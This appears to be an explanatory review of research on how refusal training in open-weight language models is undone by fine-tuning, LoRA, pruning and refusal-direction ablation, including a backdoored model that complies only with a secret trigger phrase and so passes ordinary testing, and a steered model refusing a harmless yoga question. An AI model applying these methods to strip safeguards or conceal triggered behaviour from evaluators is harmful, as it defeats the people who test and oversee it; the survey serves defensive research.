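# How Well Refusal Training Survives Fine-Tuning, Pruning and Low-Rank Weight Edits

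## Refusal training and how its durability is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies that build chat models train them to decline harmful requests, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. Researchers call this refusal training. Some companies also publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change these open-weight models. Changing the weights may affect whether a model still refuses.

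Most later work starts from three studies. In two of them, a small amount of further training removed most refusals: *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) and *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023). In the third, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), deleting or editing a small part of the weights had the same effect.

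### From a pretrained model to one that refuses

Training begins with pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model is good at continuing a document, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question, let alone decline one. Developers usually train it to do both in two further steps.

In the first step, which is supervised, developers collect pairs of requests and good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Some of the pairs match a harmful request with a refusal. The second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same request, people mark the ones they prefer, and a second model learns to predict those preferences. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the chat model to produce answers that the second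 model rates highly. Some developers replace some of the human raters with an AI system. All three of the early studies used Llama 2-Chat, Meta's open-weight family, which went through both steps, with repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data.

Both steps make some answers more likely and others less likely, without deleting anything the model learned in pretraining. Wei and colleagues cite two earlier papers that examined what such training changes inside a model. Lee and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small older model, against toxic text and found that it kept the ability to produce such text but had learned to bypass the regions that elicit it. Jain and colleagues (2023) compared the effect of fine-tuning to a wrapper around a largely unchanged core model. This evidence is suggestive, since GPT-2 is far from a modern chat model and toxicity is not the same as dangerous knowledge.

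Asking the same question many times gives a more direct sign. Chat models normally draw each answer at random from a range of possible ones, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on another. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to the smallest Llama 2-Chat model in their original wording. With one answer per request, a model acting as judge found no harmful answers. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the figure near 42%. If each independent attempt gets past the refusal with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, or about 60% for p = 1% and K = 90. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that refusal training suppresses harmful answers without excluding them. They leave this as a hypothesis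 because 100 answers also give the judge 100 chances to make a mistake.

### Hosted fine-tuning and released weights

Hosted fine-tuning is one of two situations in which people outside the developer can change a model. The developer keeps the weights on its servers. A customer uploads a dataset, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the resulting model over the network without seeing the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes over the data. The developer can screen the uploaded data, mix refusal examples into it, test the finished model before handing it over, and monitor its use afterwards.

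A public release removes all of that. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that access rules do little to restrain someone who already has the files, and the developer cannot filter the inputs or outputs of a model running on another person's machine. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before release, during a customer's fine-tuning, or after it. The last two kinds need a company in control of the process, so open-weight models are left with only the defences built in before release. Lermen and colleagues also stress that a developer cannot recall a released model that later turns out to be dangerous.

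Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. They distinguish the average case, whether an ordinary user will break the safeguard by accident, from the worst case, whether a determined attacker can break it on purpose. They compare worst-case claims to the ratings on household safes. A TL-15 safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A claim of durability needs to state similar limits on the attack. Many papers use the term tamper resistance for nearly the same property. *TamperTest*, a testing framework for open-weight models, defines it as a model's ability to keep both its safety limits and its general capabilities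 during adversarial fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and low-rank edits

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Write θ for the current weights and Δθ for the change to them. Each training example i has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions from whoever runs the model), a user's request uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. Training searches for the Δθ that makes this sum, the loss, as small as possible:

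Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability the changed model assigns to the target answer. The loss falls as the target answers become more likely. For example, a target with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss, while one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1.

Supervised refusal training and harmful fine-tuning both minimise this loss, which has no term for harm. Refusal training uses refusals as the targets, while harmful fine-tuning, which aims to make a model comply with harmful requests, uses compliant answers. Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary data and is done without harmful intent, but its loss also has no term that preserves the earlier refusals.

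Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, and each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the output becomes Wx + BAx. If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, it has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096, so together they have 65,536 entries, about 0.4% as many as W. People can share the trained pair as a small separate file and attach it to the original model.

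Pruning sets chosen weights to zero, without any training on new answers. Engineers usually use it to make models smaller. For example, a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3) turns the input (1, 1) into the output (3, 7). If the 3 in the second row is set to zero, the same input gives (3, 4), so only the second number in the output changes.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has rank one because its two outputs are always equal. A low-rank edit adds or subtracts a low-rank matrix like this one. Subtracting it from the earlier example changes all four entries and leaves the rows (1, 0) and (3, 2). The output for the input (1, 1) changes from (3, 7) to (1, 5), but the output for (1, −1) is still (1, 1). A low-rank edit can therefore change every entry in a matrix without changing the output for many inputs.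 LoRA produces low-rank edits by training, while Wei and colleagues computed theirs directly from the model's internal activity.

### Counting refusals and scoring harm

The easiest way to measure refusal is to search each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The refusal rate is the share of answers that contain such a phrase, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests answered without one. Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on phrase matching, but for one of their two test sets they also had a person read all 886 answers from their largest modified Llama model. Wei and colleagues used phrase matching to compute attack success rates on 100 harmful requests.

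Phrase matching makes mistakes in both directions. Qi and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that, when asked for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism, wrote an article concluding that no such link exists. The answer contained no refusal phrase, so phrase matching counted it as a successful attack. In another case, a model gave the harmful instructions, but phrase matching counted the answer as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal", which was on the phrase list. The errors do not cancel out. For one fine-tuned model, phrase matching flagged 44.55% of the answers as harmful, while a model judge flagged 31.8%. For another, phrase matching flagged about 77% and the judge 88.8%.

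Gibberish is a worse problem, because phrase matching counts it as a success when it contains no apology. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Guarani, phrase matching counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes. A judge that also checked whether the answers were specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). Of the 50 answers they read from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. In the experiment with 100 answers per request, phrase matching gave a success rate of 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text. These attacks relied on the wording of requests, but the problem also affects tests of weight changes, since a damaged model can produce nonsense that contains no apology.

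A model judge reads the request and the answer together and scores the answer against written rules. The judge that Qi and colleagues built from GPT-4 gives a score from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it fully complies, violating the developer's usage policy). They report the average score and the harmfulness rate, the share of answers that score 5, over 330 requests in 11 categories. To check the judge, four of the researchers scored 400 answers themselves. Agreement was moderate on the five-point scale, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.539 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Kappa rose to 0.792 when they reduced the scores to harmful or not harmful. The judge is thus more reliable for a yes-or-no verdict than for separating a 4 from a 5, which the harmfulness rate depends on.

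The StrongREJECT score tries to measure how much an answer would help the person asking. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a judge decide whether the model refused and then rate the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and again for how convincing it is. After rescaling, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest rating on both scales. A compliant answer rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625, and one rated 5 on both scales scores 1.

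Souly and colleagues also compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching overrated harm by 0.484, the GPT-4 judge from the 2023 study by 0.208, and StrongREJECT by only 0.012. Most of the answers came from models attacked through their prompts, so the figures may not hold for models with altered weights. Still, they are a good reason to distrust a very high attack success rate measured only by phrase matching.

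StrongREJECT's test set has 313 questions, which its creators consider too few to measure a model's robustness definitively. Its scoring rewards specific and convincing answers, but such answers can still be wrong. The comparison with human judgments covered only particular judge models, so a different judge, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues used, may not be as accurate.

### Utility and repeated tests

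A model that has lost the ability to write sensible text will also stop refusing, so researchers measure utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks, alongside refusal. Lermen and colleagues used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to an everyday scene. Wei and colleagues averaged accuracy over six such tests. When they deleted the weights that scored highest for safety, the model stopped refusing altogether, but its average accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Three of the six tests offer two choices and the other three generally offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. Judged only by the phrase count, the attack was a complete success, even though it left the model useless in practice.

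For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues report the highest StrongREJECT score among the modified versions that lost no more than 10% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Allowing a 20% loss raises the harm scores. With no limit, some models look very harmful but may no longer be capable of giving real help. The 10% limit is a convention, and one benchmark only roughly measures a model's overall capability, though large drops on MMLU-Pro usually came with large drops elsewhere. An average can also hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. On a set of legal tasks, Qi and colleagues found that one of their fine-tuned models got worse at yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but better at free-form questions.

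Even with good measures of harm and utility, a single test is weak evidence of durability. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the published tests of two defences against fine-tuning and found that both could fail when they changed only the random seed. Different training code or a small change to the prompt format at test time could also alter the outcome. Because a defence may survive one run by chance, Hossain and colleagues search over many training configurations and report the worst result they find. Most studies compare only the start and end of fine-tuning. *TamperTest* also takes measurements throughout the run, which distinguishes a model that loses its refusals at once from one that loses them slowly.

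## Fine-tuning experiments on ordinary and hardened models

In an early systematic study, Qi and colleagues measured how much refusal survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, on several datasets. They tested the models before and after fine-tuning on their set of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of prohibited use. The table gives the harmfulness rates, the share of answers that the GPT-4 judge scored 5 out of 5.

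| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, benign, one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, benign, one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

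The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Each comparison used the same prompt before and after training, so the prompt does not explain the increases.

### Harmful and benign training data

None of the ten openly harmful training examples appeared among the test requests, so the models had learned to answer harmful requests in general, beyond the ten they were trained on. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the training cost less than $0.20. Developers use thousands or millions of examples to make a model safe, and Qi and colleagues took the difference in the number of examples as a sign that refusal training makes fairly superficial changes.

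The ten examples with no openly harmful content tested data screening, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The effect of fine-tuning on them depended on the length of training. In the shortest run compared, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 7.3%, while Llama already reached 54.2%. OpenAI's moderation tool also missed most of the openly harmful data. It flagged 17 of 100 harmful requests and 21 of the matching answers, and the fine-tuning service accepted the whole set. The GPT-4 judge flagged all 100, so a better filter for openly harmful data was possible at the time.

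Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Fine-tuning on them did much less damage than fine-tuning on the harmful sets, but the harmfulness rate still rose in every case. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected categories. Training Llama more aggressively than Meta's guidelines recommend generally made it lose more of its refusals.

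These figures come from two 2023 models. The judge scored violations of a usage policy, not how much damage an answer could do. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the results before publication, so the hosted service may have changed since.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens refusal. One explanation is gradient conflict, in which a few unusual examples push the weights in directions that undo the refusal training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small benign sets chosen for high conflict, for low conflict or at random. All three kinds damaged refusal to a similar degree, so gradient conflict does not fully explain the effect. Across their experiments, 100 benign examples raised the attack success rate from near 0% to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

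Guo and colleagues propose that refusal depends on a narrow link between the model's internal recognition of a harmful request and the words it produces. To look for this link, they measured how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in the weights. For each example, they computed the gradient g, which gives the effect of each weight on the log-probability of the right answer, and then averaged the matrices ggᵀ over the examples to get the empirical Fisher matrix. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. After benign fine-tuning, this eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold for refusals in one small part of the network, but only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions.

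Fine-tuning seems to override the link between harmful requests and refusal rather than erase it. When the fine-tuned model processed a harmful request, the internal signal for refusing still grew, but the signal for complying grew more. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusal. Starting each answer with a fixed refusal-like opening also cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights. This last result is weaker evidence that the link survives, since any model that continues text will tend to finish a refusal that has already begun.

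Fine-tuning on some benign data does little harm. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a refusal-trained Llama 2 model on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and the model's harmfulness hardly changed. SST2 does less harm than Alpaca, perhaps because it trains a model to give a short label rather than to carry out all sorts of instructions.

### Mixing safety data into fine-tuning

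Qi and colleagues also tested a remedy on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was to add safety data (harmful requests paired with refusals) to the fine-tuning set. When the set contained 100 harmful examples, adding 10 safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 72.1%, adding 50 lowered it to 26.4%, and adding 100 to 23.0%. When the set contained the 10 examples with no openly harmful content, adding 10 safety examples lowered the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%.

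The remedy was less effective against the effects of benign fine-tuning. With Alpaca, 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 examples lowered it to only 22.1%. None of the mixtures restored the model's original rate.

Only a company that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can require the training data to include safety examples. Developers of training software could include them by default, which would help people whose fine-tuning removes refusals by accident, but an attacker can leave them out.

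A hosting company can also test the finished model, but this check can miss harmful behavior too. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse normally unless a request contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the phrase added, so a company that ran only the ordinary test would have found little harmful behavior.

### The cost of changing a large model

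Lermen and colleagues showed that a small budget was enough to undo refusal training in a much larger model, Llama 2-Chat 70B. They used LoRA with quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight, 70 billion weights take up about 70 gigabytes, half as much as at the usual 16 bits. They needed only one graphics processor (GPU) and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data.

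The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the modified one refused 5 (0.6%). The MMLU score was 0.62 before the modification and 0.63 after, and HellaSwag went from 0.82 to 0.83, so the loss of refusals did not come from general damage to the model. When the test included another 103 requests about copyright, which the training data did not cover, the modified model refused only 1.9% of all requests.

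For comparison, Lermen and colleagues tried a simple prompt-based attack on the unmodified Llama models, using a different set of requests. The models still refused 35% to 55% of them, so changing the weights was far more effective than changing the prompt. The researchers did not grade how useful the harmful answers were, and they withheld the modified weights, the training data and the exact method.

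*Badllama 3* (Volkov, July 2024) put the cost of removing refusals at under $0.50 for Llama 3 8B and under $2.50 for Llama 3 70B.

### A search for the worst case across 21 models

The early experiments did not show whether other models would resist attack better, or whether the results depended on a lucky choice of training settings. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack. The nine attacks included several types of harmful fine-tuning, two types of benign fine-tuning, and one method that alters the model's internal activity while it runs. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result within the 10% cap on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy.

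Every model's worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74. A model that answered every request, with answers rated 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness, would score 0.75. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some of them were already weak at refusing, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack. Picking the highest of many noisy results also raises these scores a little, though probably not enough to matter here.

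Benign fine-tuning did less damage than the malicious attacks, as in the 2023 study. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 after the attacks.

The cap on lost accuracy excludes models too damaged to help an attacker much. Without it, the search selected a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had dropped from 59% to 18%. Random guessing would score about 10%, since most questions have ten options.

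Hossain and colleagues also compared chat models with the pretrained versions they came from. If refusal training made weights harder to misuse, the chat models should score lower after an attack. In the Qwen3 family they generally did. The 4-billion-parameter chat model averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, against 0.84 for its pretrained version. In the Llama 3 family, the chat models scored higher. They refused about as often as the pretrained models after the attacks but wrote better answers to harmful requests.

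Larger models were no better at keeping their refusals in preliminary tests. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. A second attack on the two Qwen models gave 0.88 and 0.89. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the tests covered only two large models, with at most two attacks on each.

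### Training against simulated attacks

Some researchers try to make refusals harder to remove before the weights go out. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It starts with a model that already has a safeguard and repeats a cycle. Each time, it runs a short fine-tuning attack on the current model, measures how unsafe the attacked version is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

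λ₁ · E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_safety is high when the attacked model is unsafe, and L_retain is high when the unattacked model has lost ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two terms. It takes a lot of computation to work out exactly how a change in θ would alter the whole course of an attack, so TAR treats the attack's effect on the weights as a constant added to θ.

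In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, the method made refusal only modestly more resistant to fine-tuning. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate was 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 63.9% for the TAR version. The score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. TAR was much better at keeping a model from answering expert-level questions related to weapons. After attacks, a TAR model got 35.2% of the biosecurity questions right, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model and 25% for guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that protection was weaker against some attacks unlike those in training. Qi, Wei and colleagues also found that two defences, including TAR, could fail after a change of random seed.

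Hossain and colleagues tested the developers' released TAR model. Its worst-case StrongREJECT score was 0.12 below that of the undefended model, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. When a model judge graded the answers regardless of format, accuracy rose only to 0.24, so formatting errors explain only a small part of the gap. A less capable model may write fewer of the specific, convincing answers that StrongREJECT rewards, which could explain some of TAR's apparent benefit.

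The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. With a second automated judge, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model, a much wider gap. Hossain and colleagues then applied TAR themselves to three models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but did not improve it on the other two.

### A defence for a weaker attacker

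Booster, the defence that Huang and colleagues developed, simulates just one step of harmful fine-tuning. Let f(w) be the model's loss on refusal examples and h(w) its loss on harmful ones, where w stands for the weights. Harmful fine-tuning works by lowering h. Booster trains the model to minimise

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w′)]

where w′ is the weights after one simulated harmful step. The bracket measures how much that step helps the attacker. If it lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.4, the penalty is 0.6λ, and if it lowers the loss only to 2.9, the penalty is 0.1λ. The model therefore learns to refuse while also becoming slower to learn from harmful examples.

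Huang and colleagues designed Booster for a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. This is easier to defend than a public release, where the attacker can choose all the data and train for as long as they like. Hossain and colleagues tested both situations. For the company's situation, they limited the length of training, made only 2% of the data harmful, and also let the defender search for good settings.

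Against this weakened attack, a tuned Booster cut the StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, the best result for any defence in the comparison. On the pretrained Llama-3-8B, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the score was 0.82 or higher for every tested version of Booster and TAR, tuned or not. So Booster may be useful to a company that runs a fine-tuning service, but these results give little reason to rely on it for open weights.

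### Longer attacks

If a defence resists fine-tuning, the attacker can also keep training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) examined fifteen defences and sorted them by what they try to prevent. Anchoring defences, such as TAR and Booster, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse as it does. Both kinds prepare for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated training run. The defender has to settle on a design before release, and the attacker can then go beyond the attack it was designed for.

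To test this, the researchers applied six of the defences, including Booster, to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points during the attack. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and the StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended with scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

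A defence could slow an attack considerably and still let harmfulness rise above its starting score, so comparing the defended model with the undefended one is more informative. The results of that comparison varied. In several runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability, which is what a self-destruction defence aims for. VAA, an anchoring defence, kept harmfulness low at every measurement on one model, Zephyr-7B-β. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly describes tamper resistance as a central open problem because current safeguards typically fail against changes to the weights.

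## Pruning and low-rank edits: removing the weights behind refusal

Fine-tuning experiments measure how easily a model loses its refusals, but they don't identify the weights that produce them. Wei and colleagues asked whether some weights contribute to refusal and little else, since deleting those would leave a capable model that no longer refuses. Their paper calls these weights "neurons", a word that usually means a unit of the network with many weights attached but here means a single entry in a weight matrix.

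### Separating refusal from ordinary ability

Wei and colleagues gave each weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat two scores, one for refusals and one for ordinary tasks. The refusal examples were the model's own replies to a set of 420 harmful requests. The ordinary examples came from Alpaca, minus anything related to safety. On a single example, the score of a weight w is

|w × ∂L/∂w|

where L is the loss on the answer. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if w became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. This is only an estimate, because the gradient also changes as the weight moves. The final score is the average over all the examples.

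A high refusal score does not mean that a weight serves only refusal. To turn down a request, a model also has to understand it and write a grammatical reply. The method therefore takes the weights with high refusal scores and drops those that also score high on ordinary tasks. Suppose a row of ten weights has these invented scores:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
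| Refusal score | 9 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary score | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Weights 1, 3, 5 and 8 have the four highest refusal scores. But weights 1 and 5 are also among the five most important for ordinary tasks, so the method keeps them and deletes only 3 and 8.

The low-rank version applies the same logic to directions instead of single weights. For each matrix, the researchers found the directions that account for most of its output during refusals and those that account for most of its output on ordinary tasks. They then subtracted only the part of the refusal directions that is at right angles to the ordinary ones. For example, if ordinary tasks use the direction (1, 0) and refusals use (0.8, 0.6), the edit keeps (0.8, 0), which lies along the ordinary direction, and subtracts (0, 0.6).

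Deleting less than 3% of the weights this way brought the attack success rate close to 100%. Average accuracy on the six ordinary tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the original model. One low-rank edit raised the attack success rate to 71% under normal use and left accuracy at 0.58. The rate rose to 97% when the researchers combined this edit with manipulated prompts, and to 91% when they combined it with a different way of sampling answers. Results on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat were similar.

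Preserving the model's accuracy required separating refusal from ordinary ability. Without that step, deleting the top-scoring weights left accuracy at about the level of guessing. Removing only the top refusal direction, out of 4,096, also left it near that level, at 0.38.

Wei and colleagues also tried to locate refusal through the model's ability to recognise harm. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of the text. For more than half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers removed fewer refusals than deleting the isolated weights, for the same loss in the model's accuracy. Information about harm thus seems to be widespread in the network, while refusal seems to depend on a smaller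 part of it.

These results are limited because all the models came from one family and the researchers counted refusals by matching phrases. The fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.50 is also larger than it looks. If guessing gives about 0.375, the model lost nearly two fifths of its advantage over guessing. The low-rank edit avoided this loss, but it left more refusals in place under normal use.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, later repeated the weight-removal procedure on four chat models, using a different importance score. In three of them, the attack success rate reached at least 85% while accuracy dropped by less than 8%. In Llama 3 8B, it reached 88%, but accuracy dropped by 13%. This test also relied on phrase matching, but it suggests that the result is not limited to Llama 2.

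### Fine-tuning with the refusal weights frozen

Wei and colleagues suggested that refusal is fragile because it depends on so few weights. If so, freezing those weights during fine-tuning should preserve refusal. To test this, they froze some of the weights, starting with those most important for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary Alpaca examples. The table shows the attack success rates afterwards.

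| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against very short fine-tuning but made almost no difference against fine-tuning on 100 examples, even when the frozen share was more than 20 times the share whose deletion had disabled refusal. Wei and colleagues think fine-tuning may create new routes through the network that bypass the original refusal mechanism. The frozen weights may also receive different inputs once the weights around them change.

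So sparsity is at most part of the explanation. It can explain why deleting a few weights removes refusal, but fine-tuning can remove it without changing those weights.

### One direction, or the first few words

Another account of refusal is based on activations, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction along which activations differed, on average, between harmful and harmless requests. If the direction is (1, 0), removing it from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

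The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the direction removed, the models answered many of them. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous. These two tests are stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the activations changed whether the models refused.

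A rank-one edit to the weights makes the removal permanent. In the largest model of each of the five families, this edit changed the MMLU score by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. By contrast, removing the top refusal direction in the earlier pruning study ruined the model. The results probably differ because Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, which cancels out much of what the two have in common, including general language ability.

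The edit did not remove every refusal. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 79.9% without a system prompt and 22.6% with Meta's default prompt. Arditi and colleagues also say that it is unclear what the direction represents, and that it may be something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions for them. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model cannot do. Steering a model along any of these directions still gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing directions showed that several components contribute to refusal, so a single direction may be enough to switch refusal on or off without being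 the whole mechanism.

In a third account, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. On the 330-request test, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Pretraining alone had taught Llama 2 how a refusal usually continues. When the researchers started the pretrained model's answers with the opening words of a refusal, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words.

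To see where in an answer refusal training has its effect, they compared the chat model with its pretrained version word by word. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the chat model's probability for each possible next word and q is the pretrained model's. If an answer can open only with a refusal or an agreement, and the chat model gives these probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 while the pretrained model gives them 0.30 and 0.70, the divergence is about 1.14. If the two options for a later word have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50 in one model and 0.45 and 0.55 in the other, the divergence is about 0.005. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the measured divergence on harmful answers was much higher for the first few words than for later ones.

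Qi, Panda and colleagues trace this pattern to the training data. People rarely write supervised training examples that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets little training on how to recover from a harmful opening.

### What each account predicts

If a few weights carry refusal, deleting them should disable it and freezing them should protect it, but only the first prediction held up. If refusal depends on a single direction, suppressing that direction should be enough to disable it, and refusal should be harder to disable in a model with several independent signals. If refusal depends mainly on the answer's opening words, a small change to their probabilities should greatly change the whole answer.

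The speed of harmful fine-tuning fits this last prediction. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few words of the response changed the most. This account also fits the freezing test, since many different weight changes can make an opening such as "I cannot" less likely.

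The accounts are compatible because they describe different stages of the same process. Some weights may produce a signal along the refusal direction, which then makes the model more likely to begin with a refusal. But fine-tuning does not have to erase that signal. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, a stronger signal for complying overrode it.

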